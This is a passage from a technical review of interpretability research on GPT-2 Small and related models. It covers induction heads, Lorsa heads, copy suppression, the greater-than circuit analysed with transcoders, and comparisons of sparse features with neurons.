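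Explaining an induction head doesn't always require sparse features. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies six masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Every hidden token has the same embedding, so an induction head can't match on the token itself. The study splits the attention scores into terms according to which parts of the model supplied them, such as a first-layer head or the embedding. In every induction head it selected, the largest term came from matching the identity of a neighbouring token, which the same kind of first-layer head had written at both positions. This term added 2.7 to 8.3 to the score, and every other term added less than 2.4. When so few parts can contribute, a list of heads is enough to explain the attention. In a model with many layers, each head's output mixes more kinds of information, so splitting it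 into features should help more.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* uses a method that needs no learned dictionary. It looks for subspaces, each spanned by a small set of directions, in which a head's queries and keys line up. It finds some for categories of meaning and some for *binding*, which is keeping track of which things belong together. The method has the same aim as the feature pairs, but describes a match by a subspace instead of a list of terms.

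### Replacing attention layers with narrow heads

Analysis with feature pairs still relies on the model's own attention heads. He et al. replace these with narrower heads, using a method called *Low-Rank Sparse Attention* (Lorsa). A Lorsa layer receives the same input as the original attention layer and learns to predict its output, much as a transcoder does for an MLP. In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original heads.

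Each Lorsa head reads one direction $\mathbf w_v$ from the residual stream and writes one direction $\mathbf w_o$. Its activity at token $i$ is a single number,

$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,(\mathbf w^h_v\cdot\mathbf x_j)$$

where $\mathbf x_j$ is the layer's input at token $j$ and $A^h_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight. At each token, only the 64 heads with the largest activity contribute to the output. An SAE feature for an attention layer also has one output direction, but an encoder computes its strength after the original heads have already attended. A Lorsa head has an attention pattern of its own, so researchers can ask why it attended to a token even if the original model spreads that job over several heads.

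One Lorsa head predicts "you" by induction. It reads features for "you" and "your" and raises the logit of "you". Its attention comes mainly from matching the current token with an earlier "you" that followed the same token. The matching tokens include words that often come before "you", such as "with", "thank" and "do". This single unit therefore describes both where the head attends and what it writes, which an SAE feature for the same layer doesn't do. He et al. also found Lorsa heads that perform induction for "ve", for last names, for abbreviations, after "and" or "with", and in Italian.

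In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, a language model given examples explained Lorsa heads better than SAE features in 6 and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. By this measure, Lorsa heads are about as easy to interpret as SAE features, though automated scores like this can also be high for random models.

Giving each Lorsa head a smaller QK circuit made the reconstruction clearly worse, so He and colleagues kept the QK circuits at their original size and had each group of 64 heads share one. A layer with 6,000 heads therefore has only 96 different attention patterns. The heads in some groups are related, but those in others have no obvious connection. He and colleagues suggest that induction may need a large QK circuit because the head has to match many different "preceding token is X" features.

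Lorsa can break up each attention layer, but its more serious limitation for induction is that it has not yet recovered the two-step circuit across layers that made induction a standard example. In early attempts, He and colleagues did not find Lorsa heads connected through queries or keys, as the previous-token head and the induction head are. Most Lorsa heads are also inactive, and Lorsa's errors resemble those of SAEs trained on the same layers, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same information.

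*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) later tried to improve the training by starting each group of Lorsa heads from the directions that one original head uses, instead of from random ones. It suggests that the same idea might help transcoders. The narrow heads still share their QK circuits in groups.

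## Copy suppression and heads with more than one job

In IOI, the negative name mover L10H7 lowers the logit of the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head on ordinary web text and found that one general rule explains most of its behavior there. This account will be hard to improve on with features, because it applies to all kinds of text, comes with a score, and already describes the head's output with a small set of directions.

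### How copy suppression works

Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 Small copy "love" and predict it as the next word. Attention head L10H7 then attends from "and" to "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war". McDougall and colleagues call this *copy suppression* and divide it into three steps: prior copying, attention and suppression.

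They checked the last two steps in the head's weights. A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector called the token's *unembedding*. Let the rows of $W_U$ be the unembeddings, and let the columns of $E$ be the outputs of the model's first MLP for each token by itself. Then

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,E\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U\,W_{QK}\,E$$

are tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the first table, the column for "love" lists how much the head changes each logit when it attends to "love". For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own entry was among the ten most negative in its column. In the second table, the row for "love" lists how strongly the head would attend to each token while the model is predicting "love". For 95.7% of tokens, the largest entry was the token's own.

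On real text, the 5% of predictions where L10H7 helps the model most account for half of the head's total benefit. All three steps were present in 80% of the cases sampled from that 5%. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", for example, the head makes the model less likely to predict "Adobe" again, and the actual next word is "passwords".

In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. By the same rule, the head should have nothing to suppress without that prediction. When McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from prompts with three unrelated names, L10H7 attended almost equally to both names. Copy suppression also accounts for some of the backup behaviour in IOI. After the researchers removed the name movers, the two negative heads lowered "Mary" less than before,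 and this reduction made up 39% of the compensation by later heads.

L10H7 also suppresses the token that induction predicts, and does so more than any other head in GPT-2 Small. Researchers who studied the head separately on IOI and on repeated sequences might have described two special-purpose mechanisms instead of one. In the published version of the paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) also report copy suppression heads in Llama-2 7B and 13B, though the heads are weaker in larger models.

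### An ablation that keeps only the rule

To measure how much of the head's behavior this rule explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. The head's output at each token is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to, and their *copy suppression-preserving ablation* restricts this sum in two ways.

The output restriction cuts each vector down to the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. If $\mathbf r_j$ is the vector from token $j$ and $\hat{\mathbf u}_j$ is that token's unembedding, scaled to length 1, the ablation replaces $\mathbf r_j$ with

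$$\mathbf r_j'=\min(0,\ \mathbf r_j\cdot\hat{\mathbf u}_j)\,\hat{\mathbf u}_j$$

As an invented example, let $\mathbf r_j=(-3,\,-1)$ and $\hat{\mathbf u}_j=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The dot product is −2.6, so the ablation replaces $\mathbf r_j$ with about $(-1.6,\,-2.1)$. If the dot product were positive, the ablation would discard the vector.

The attention restriction keeps the vectors from the 5% of tokens in the text so far that the model predicts are most likely to come next, and replaces the others with their averages. To find these tokens, the researchers use the *logit lens*, which computes logits from an unfinished residual stream as if it were the final one. On the example prompt, only the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit of "love" is kept.

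The score compares the result with mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the logits, which is the route for most of its effect on the loss:

$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline D_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

Each $\overline D$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. The output restriction alone preserved 81.1% of the head's effect, the attention restriction alone 95.2%, and the two together 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changes the predictions most, the two together preserved 88.1%.

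Restricting what the head writes loses 18.9 percentage points, and the other restriction loses 4.8. Applying both loses 23.1 points, which is close to the sum of the separate losses. Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from what the head writes, at least by this measure.

L10H7's score of 76.9% is the highest, but it is less impressive given that many other heads in layers 9 to 11 score above 50% on the same test. The ablation keeps a head's real attention weights and part of its output, so it will preserve some of the effect of almost any late head.

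The share of the effect preserved also depends on the measure. The restricted head preserves 82% of L10H7's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when the researchers count the size of each change and ignore its direction. L10H7 worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it, and these changes cancel in the 82% figure. The head may also change the logit of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct, which affects the loss but hardly affects the KL divergence.

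### A dictionary that needs no training

The unembeddings already work like a sparse dictionary. There are about 50,000 of them in a 768-dimensional space, and only a few matter at any point in the text. Each one belongs to a known token, so nobody has to train this dictionary or guess what its directions mean. A single rule describes how L10H7 uses all the unembeddings.

A learned dictionary is at a disadvantage here because it may have too few features. The SAE that Kissane and colleagues trained on layer 10 has 24,576 features to cover all 12 heads in the layer, about half as many as there are tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports that 41% of them are almost never active, which leaves about 14,500. If copy suppression needs a separate feature for each token, most tokens can't have one.

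But the SAE is sometimes sparser than the fixed dictionary. At the 1,000th token of a text, the attention restriction keeps the vectors from about 50 tokens, while the SAE averages 16 active features for the whole layer. The head gives little attention to many of those 50 tokens, so a good SAE might need only a few features to reproduce the same effect.

Features might also improve on single tokens when the head suppresses related words. After attending to "prisons", L10H7 may lower "prison" more than "prisons". In 42% of cases where the head gave a token at least 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as a plural, another form of the same verb, or the same word capitalized. The output restriction keeps only the direction of the exact token, so it loses part of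 this effect. A single feature for all forms of "prison" could preserve more of it, but so could a list of related tokens, which needs no training.

A Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis, a tool for exploring attention heads, similarly explains inexact, or "fuzzy", induction as induction on features instead of tokens.

### When does suppression switch on?

McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it will be. The 95.2% result for the attention restriction leaves this unexplained, because the ablation keeps the head's real attention to the remaining tokens. The result shows where the head's effect comes from but not what makes the head attend there.

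The researchers also tested a stricter explanation by recomputing the attention. For each token the head could attend to, they kept only the part of the query input that lies along that token's unembedding. If only the model's prediction of that token mattered, this would reproduce the attention pattern. The recomputed attention preserved only 25% of the head's effect. The correct pattern would have preserved 100%, because the researchers did not restrict the head's output.

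A second version also used the unembeddings of related words, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. This raised the score to 61%, but required about 100,000 fitted numbers. In 57 of 6,000 test cases, the predictions still differed from the model's by a KL divergence of at least 0.1. The head attended most to a capitalised word in 39 of the 57. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that their method misses some cases of copy suppression, rather than that the head has an entirely different job.

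On the IOI task, the researchers split the name movers' contribution to L10H7's query into a part along the unembedding of the indirect object and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part mattered slightly more for making the head attend to the indirect object instead of the subject, but they don't know what it represents.

A learned dictionary could contribute most here. The perpendicular part might encode that the predicted word is a name, or that the model copied it from the text instead of predicting it from general knowledge. No single token's unembedding would represent either fact well, but an SAE could have a feature for each.

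### What suppression features show so far

Kissane and colleagues found suppression features in layer 10. Their example, feature 1610 (L10.F1610), strongly lowers the logit of a token that has already appeared in the text, and direct feature attribution (DFA) traces its activity to the earlier occurrences. According to the decoder weights, head L10H7 contributes most to the feature.

So an SAE trained without labels can recover at least some of the head's known job. This helps confirm the earlier account of copy suppression but adds no new detail to it. A few examples don't show how many tokens the dictionary covers, and the damage the late-layer SAEs do to IOI suggests that it may miss many.

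Nobody seems to have scored SAE features on the measure that gave 76.9%. A fair test of the output would use a dictionary trained on L10H7 alone, since a feature in a dictionary for the whole layer may be active because of other heads. Researchers would keep only a set $K$ of suppression features and replace the head's output with

$$\hat{\mathbf z}=\mathbf b+\sum_{i\in K} f_i\,\mathbf d_i$$

where $\mathbf b$ is a constant that includes the average contribution of the features left out. A feature would belong to $K$ if the token whose logit it lowers most is also the main source of its activity. Researchers would have to fix this rule in advance, leave out the error term, and measure the effect explained on the same kind of text.

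The result should be compared with 81.1%, the score for the output restriction alone, because both versions keep the head's real attention. Scoring all the features together would also help. If that score fell below 81.1%, the dictionary would be a poor reconstruction of the head. If it were 95% and the suppression features alone scored 80%, the remaining features would be worth examining for a second job. Running the same test on other late heads, and with a dictionary of mostly random directions, would show how much of the score comes from the method itself.

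To test the attention as well, researchers would rebuild L10H7's queries from a few labelled features of the residual stream, recompute the attention pattern, and compare the result with 25% and 61%. A score above 61% from a few dozen features would clearly improve on the token directions.

Features can reproduce a head's attention pattern without explaining it. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* describes SAEs for the queries and keys of the name mover L9H9 that approximately reproduced its attention in an IOI prompt. The strongest match was between a query feature for "first names have appeared earlier" and a key feature for first names. But this match was the strongest for both mentions of "John" as well as for "Mary", so it couldn't explain why the head attends more to "Mary".

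### How many jobs does a head have?

Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads do more than one thing, based on one person's judgement of the ten features most closely tied to each head.

| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features are related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All but one or two are related | 8 | 5.5% |
| The features fall into two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
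| The features have several unrelated meanings | 118 | 81.9% |

The estimate depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of L5H10 respond to a text's topic and raise the logits of related words. The annotator counted these topics as separate jobs, but acknowledged that one could call the head a general "context" head. Ten features is also a small sample, and the selection favours features that depend on a single head, so it can miss work that several heads share.

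L10H2 is a clearer case, since Kissane and colleagues found that ablating it harmed both copying digits and completing web addresses. Some of its top features copy a digit, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", where the second "8" repeats the first. Others raise the logits of plausible characters after "pic.twitter.com/".

*We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs* (robertzk, 2024) also lists L10H7 as a "copy suppression head", among the heads whose features matched earlier descriptions. The annotator mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had studied, which makes the match more convincing. But the label doesn't mean that L10H7 has only one job. The paper's table of notable heads doesn't include it, and the paper doesn't say whether it was one of the 14 candidates.

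The survey and the ablation also measure different things. The survey counts the kinds of features a head has but doesn't measure how much each kind matters, so one job could account for 95% of a head's effect and the head would still appear to have many. The ablation measures how much of the head's effect one job explains, but the unexplained part could come from other jobs or from an imperfect description of the first.

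Features should help most with heads like L10H2, which no short rule fully describes. A digit-copying circuit made of heads has to include all of L10H2, while one made of features could leave out the part that completes web addresses. Ablating the whole head confirmed that it does both jobs, but didn't show that the features separate them. To test that, researchers could remove only the digit-copying features and see whether the model still completes web addresses as well as before.

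Features should help much less when a head applies one rule to many tokens. For example, L8H1 copies prepositions such as "with", "from" and "to", and its top features cover different prepositions. Listing these features takes longer than stating the rule, and a preposition with no feature in the dictionary would wrongly seem to be an exception. The same applies to most of what L10H7 writes, but not to its attention, because nobody has yet found a short rule that predicts when the head will suppress a word and how strongly.

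## The greater-than circuit with transcoders

Attention heads perform most of the computation in the known accounts of IOI, induction and copy suppression. GPT-2 Small's greater-than circuit is a better test of transcoders, which replace MLPs, because the last four MLPs do its main calculation.

### Predicting a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits a year like 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. If the start year is $Y$ and the model gives end year $y$ the probability $p_y$, the main score is

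$$\text{probability difference}=\sum_{y>Y}p_y-\sum_{y\le Y}p_y$$

It averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. A second score, the cutoff sharpness $p_{Y+1}-p_{Y-1}$, measures how abruptly the probability rises at the start year and averaged 0.060.

The researchers found the circuit by path patching, using altered prompts in which the start year ends in "01". With these prompts, a component that normally raises the logits of years after 32 instead raises those of years after 01, including wrong answers. In the resulting circuit, seven heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the end of the prompt to "32" and copy it there. MLP 8 uses this information mainly to influence later MLPs. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 years after it.

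When everything outside the circuit received the altered prompts, the probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of the full model's. When only the circuit received them, the difference fell to −0.366, meaning the model gave more probability to wrong years than to correct ones.

Hanna and colleagues then studied the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10 (its MLP activations). Each neuron writes in a fixed direction $\mathbf w_i$, with a strength $a_i(Y)$ that depends on the start year. Ignoring normalisation, it adds

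$$a_i(Y)\,(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf u_y)$$

to the logit of end year $y$, where $\mathbf u_y$ is that year's unembedding. Changing the start year only rescales the same pattern. A neuron that lowers the years up to 40 and raises the later ones suits a start year of 40, but at 60 it also raises the wrong years from 41 to 60. No single neuron can therefore compute greater-than.

Most neurons had little effect. The ten most important ones together produced a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produced a much sharper one. Some had simple roles. The fourth most important always favoured later years, and the third had no effect for start years from about 10 to 50. But the researchers could not say conclusively how the MLPs compute the answer.

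Like a neuron, a transcoder feature writes one fixed direction with varying strength, so it has the same limitation. Features could make the explanation shorter or clearer, but they would still have to work together.

### Following a path through the MLPs

Transcoders split the effect of one feature on another at the same token into a fixed weight and an activation that depends on the prompt. The greater-than circuit also needs an attention step, because the start year and the prediction are at different tokens.

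Dunefsky and colleagues extend the split to paths through attention heads. Suppose that feature $j$ of the layer-0 transcoder is active at the start year with strength $z_j$, and that head L9H1 carries its output to the end of the prompt. Its contribution to feature $k$ of the MLP 10 transcoder is

$$\underbrace{A\,z_j}_{\text{depends on the prompt}}\ \underbrace{\mathbf e_k^{\top}W_{OV}\,\mathbf d_j}_{\text{fixed}}$$

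where $A$ is the head's attention weight, $\mathbf d_j$ is the direction feature $j$ writes and $\mathbf e_k$ is the direction feature $k$ reads. If $A$ is 0.5, $z_j$ is 4 and the fixed part is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. Researchers can also put a token's embedding in place of $\mathbf d_j$. This gives a *de-embedding score*, which ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it would drive feature $k$ directly.

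The formula takes the attention weight as given, but this matters less here than in IOI because the heads attend to the start year on every prompt. When Hanna and colleagues gave the heads' queries and keys information from the altered prompts, the circuit's performance fell by only 15%, while doing the same to the values destroyed performance.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and selected the MLP 10 features whose activity varied most. The strongest connections to these features through L9H1 came from layer-0 features for two-digit numbers. This held even when they computed the connections from the fixed weights alone, without any prompt. Only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so the match is unlikely to be chance.

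They plotted the three most variable features in detail. Each responds most strongly to start years in a certain range, raises the scores of end years after that range and lowers the scores of years before it. In an invented example, one feature is active for start years from 20 to 39 and raises the scores of years from 40 on, while another is active from 40 to 59 and raises the scores of years from 60 on. For a start year of 32, the first feature raises only correct answers but misses 33 to 39. With more features whose ranges overlap, the cutoff would follow the start year more closely.

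### How many features replace how many neurons?

To compare the two descriptions, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the $k$ most variable features of the MLP 10 transcoder, set the rest to zero, and measured the probability difference. They did this for every $k$ from 1 to 100, and did the same with the neurons of MLP 10.

| Units kept | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 24 | Features do better, and a handful recovers most of the performance |
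| About 24 | The features' performance drops sharply |
| All of them | The transcoder falls short of the original model, while the neurons reproduce it exactly |

The drop came from one feature, number 5315, the 24th most variable. It raises the logits of all years about equally, which the researchers suggest might explain the drop. This explanation seems incomplete, because adding the same amount to every year's logit doesn't change which years the model favours. The feature may cause the drop through MLP 11 instead. The researchers also tested the transcoder with this feature removed, a correction they could make only because they knew the right answers.

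The neurons might have done better under a different test. Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by their effect on the task, and the neurons that vary most aren't necessarily the ones that affect it most. Setting nearly 3,000 neurons to zero also removes whatever constant amount they usually add, while most transcoder features are already at zero on any given token. Mean ablation would have made the comparison fairer. The features probably give a shorter approximate account of MLP 10, but the crossover at 24 depends on these choices.

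### Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder

The interpretability company Goodfire later redid the task with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. A feature in such a transcoder reads the input of one layer's MLP but can write to the output of that MLP and of every later one. The prediction for the MLP in layer $m$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf y}^{m}=\sum_{\ell\le m}W_{dec}^{\ell\to m}\,\mathbf a^{\ell}$$

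where $\mathbf a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell$. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same signal, one feature can represent all of their work.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses a transcoder trained on 100 million tokens of web text. It has 49,152 features per layer, or about 3.4 billion weights in total, 27 times as many as GPT-2 Small. On average, 79 features were active at once. Token accuracy was 59%, which in this method usually means how often the model still picks the same next token when every MLP is replaced.

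They then built an *attribution graph* for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Such a graph shows the active features, input tokens, output logits and error terms, with lines showing how much each contributes to the next. They took the 16 features with the largest contributions to each of the ten top logits and measured how much each feature would add to the logit of every end year, across about 100 start years.

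| Feature | Start years it depends on | End years it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Little dependence | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 407684 | Little dependence | Above about 15 |
| 451291 | Inactive for some | Mostly above 39 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | From 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| 399423 | Odd numbers | Even numbers |
| 475549 | Mostly those ending in 1 | Those ending in 2 |

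The transcoder recovered features that favour later years, without the long series of patching experiments behind the original circuit. But Goodfire describes the result as somewhat less clean than the neuron account. Feature 425104, which contributes most to "18", raises the output for 62 even when the start year is 90. Yet in the texts that activate it most, it seems to respond to the larger years in a sequence. Goodfire could not explain this mismatch.

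The prompt may be part of the problem. After 1711, nearly every two-digit number is a correct answer, so a feature that simply favours large numbers gets a lot of credit. A start year of 1780 would have put more weight on features that depend on the start year. Goodfire also suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

The analysis covers only features at the last token, so it doesn't trace how information about the start year reaches that token. It also doesn't test the effect of removing or strengthening a feature. The scores therefore show what each feature would add to the logits, but don't establish that the model's output depends on it. A 2025 review of circuit tracing by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others calls attribution graphs "execution traces" of single prompts rather than general algorithms.

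### Do the features predict anything new?

The original account already made some successful predictions about new prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that the same circuit recovers 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a prompt about price ranges. The account also explains why the model gets "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" wrong. The model should choose an earlier year, but it uses the greater-than circuit and chooses a later one.

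For a number sequence such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", the circuit recovered only 67.8%. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. For the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", the model used other parts and repeated the start year. None of the feature studies tested whether transcoder features could predict which of these prompts would use the circuit.

The fixed weights make prediction easier in principle. In one blind case study, Dunefsky and colleagues examined a layer-8 feature using its connections and activations, without reading any text that activates it. They correctly concluded that it responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They predicted what the feature responds to, but did not predict the model's answers.

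If the model uses Goodfire's parity feature, even end years should be slightly more probable than odd ones after an odd start year, and removing the feature should reduce this preference. The neuron account did not suggest this effect, and neither of the original scores could reveal it. The probability difference adds even and odd years together, and the cutoff sharpness compares $Y+1$ with $Y-1$, which are either both even or both odd. The model's output probabilities would be enough to check for the preference, but Goodfire did not report this comparison.

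The narrow ranges are less of an advance, because some of the original neurons had limited ranges too. If a feature is active only for start years from 06 to 14, removing it should affect only those years. So far, features have given a shorter description of MLP 10 and some new hypotheses, but they have not led to any confirmed prediction about the model's behaviour that the neuron account had not already produced.

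### Does a transcoder copy the mechanism or only the output?

A transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output with few active features. It could do this through a different computation from the MLP's, and its features would then describe the transcoder rather than the model. Olah (2025) calls this a failure of mechanistic faithfulness and gives a simple example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*.

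The original network computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on ordinary random inputs learned the same units. But when one input, $\mathbf p=(1,1,1,0,\dots)$, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature that detects $\mathbf p$ and outputs $\mathbf p$. On that input, one active feature replaces three, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

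For example, suppose that the special feature's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and that no other feature is active. On $\mathbf p$ its activation is 1, so the transcoder's output is correct. If the first coordinate falls to 0.5, the original network's first three outputs are $(0.5,\,1,\,1)$, while the transcoder's are $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$.

The transcoder's *Jacobian*, the matrix of how each output responds to a small change in each input, differs from the original's even at $\mathbf p$. In the original, each output responds only to its own input, while in the transcoder each output responds to all three inputs. Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians, which largely removed the memorising feature, but describes the work as preliminary.

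This possibility complicates how to interpret feature 349410, which adds to the logits only for the start year 11. Goodfire compares such features to special-case lookups. GPT-2 may contain these lookups, or the transcoder may have added them. Hanna and colleagues gave some support to the first explanation when they suggested that the circuit might partly work as a lookup table. In their review, Lindsey and colleagues raise a related concern about addition. Other researchers had found evidence that models arrange numbers in a helix, but attribution graphs of the same task showed lookup features for particular combinations of inputs.

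A more direct test uses a small language model whose parts are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and only eight allowed to be active at a time. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on one of these MLPs, giving each the correct number of features and active units. The transcoder features' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the closest true neuron directions, compared with 0.465 for the SAE.

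Transcoders recover the mechanism better than SAEs do, but their average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The same transcoder had a reconstruction error of 1%, so a transcoder can match the output almost perfectly without finding the right parts. The average counts rare neurons as much as common ones, so it may understate recovery of the neurons that matter most. On the other hand, nobody knows the correct number of features for a real model.

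Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found many features that read and write almost the same directions as a single neuron, and call these *neuron features*. In one Gemma model, they compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and its MLP using

$$\frac{\langle J_{MLP},\,J_{TC}\rangle}{\lVert J_{MLP}\rVert\,\lVert J_{TC}\rVert}$$

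which is the cosine similarity of the two matrices when one treats each as a long vector. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone did just as well, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

Most of the other features also changed when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a dictionary of about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In one type of transcoder, many of the other features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, though in another type most of the features in use moved far from theirs.

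For addition in Llama-3.1 8B, the features with strong effects were again copies of neurons that earlier work had identified. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This suggests that transcoders can copy a real mechanism, but that the copied part may already be visible in the neurons.

The Jacobian score covers only small changes to the input, and Olah argues that even a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly if the MLP's features are in superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski also did not test GPT-2 Small on greater-than. Comparing the three main MLP 10 features with the most important neurons would show whether the features copy single neurons or combine several. Removing the matching neurons from the original MLP would then test whether the model uses the same combinations.

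Another risk with cross-layer transcoders is that they can skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small network that checks whether exactly one input is true in each of two pairs, then combines the results in its second layer. The transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, because training penalizes activating a new feature more than letting an active one write to another layer.

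Something similar may affect the greater-than graph. Goodfire places feature 425104 in layer 8. If the features are numbered layer by layer, all the features in the table come from layers 7 to 9. But Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 10 has the largest direct effect on the answer. Features from earlier layers can write to MLP 10's output, so the graph may attribute MLP 10's effect to them.

The original patching results suggest that later MLPs process MLP 8's output further. Altering MLP 8's direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while altering its paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. A graph in which layer-8 features only add to the final logits would hide this further processing. Transcoders trained separately for each layer would have to represent it, so they are a safer choice for this circuit, even though the GPT-2 tests that Lindsey and colleagues report generally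 favour cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity.

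## Sparse features compared with neurons

The greater-than experiments compare features with the neurons of a single MLP. Other experiments compare the two across whole models on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose the singular or plural form of a verb. In 2024, Marks and colleagues found that explaining this behaviour takes far fewer features than neurons. Two years later, Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, with a different kind of neuron and a better way of selecting them, and the advantage disappeared.

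### The subject–verb agreement benchmark

The prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether one noun, the verb's subject, is singular or plural.

| Structure | Prompt | Verb | Changed prompt | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
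| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

In the last two structures, another noun stands between the subject and the verb, so the model can't simply agree with the nearest noun.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Each feature at each token position can be part of the circuit, and so can each error term.

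The direct way to rank these units would be to replace each one's activation with its value on the changed prompt and measure the effect. With so many units this takes too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient of the output, but this fails if the unit's effect levels off. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over several points between the two activations instead. If a unit has the value $v$ on the original prompt and $v'$ on the changed one, and $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb, the score with ten points is

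$$(v-v')\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v'+\frac{i}{10}(v-v')}$$

Suppose that $m$ rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat, and that the activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one. Changing the activation from 4 to 0 therefore lowers $m$ by 1. The gradient at 4 is zero, so the simple estimate of this effect is 0. Of the ten points used by integrated gradients, only 0.4 and 0.8 lie on the rising part, so its estimate is $4\times\tfrac{2}{10}=0.8$, close to the true value of 1.

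Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 sparse features were enough to explain most of the behaviour on held-out prompts. When they applied the same method to neurons, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. Ablating a few features eliminated the model's performance, but they had to ablate hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

The faithfulness result somewhat overstates how well the features do, because each error term counts as only one unit. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The completeness result is more reliable, since ablating a few features destroyed performance even with every error term left in place. Both kinds of circuit also included the first two layers without counting them toward circuit size, because these layers mostly handle specific words, which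 differ between the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

A circuit small enough to read explained much less. Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes, and its faithfulness was 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause that modifies the subject, and the model uses them to move information about the subject to the end of that clause. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase was largely the same, which suggests that the model treats the two structures alike.

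### Which neurons to compare with

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector. Their 1,500 neurons are coordinates of the same vectors that the SAEs reconstruct, and none of these vectors has a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues therefore added the MLP activations, which do have one.

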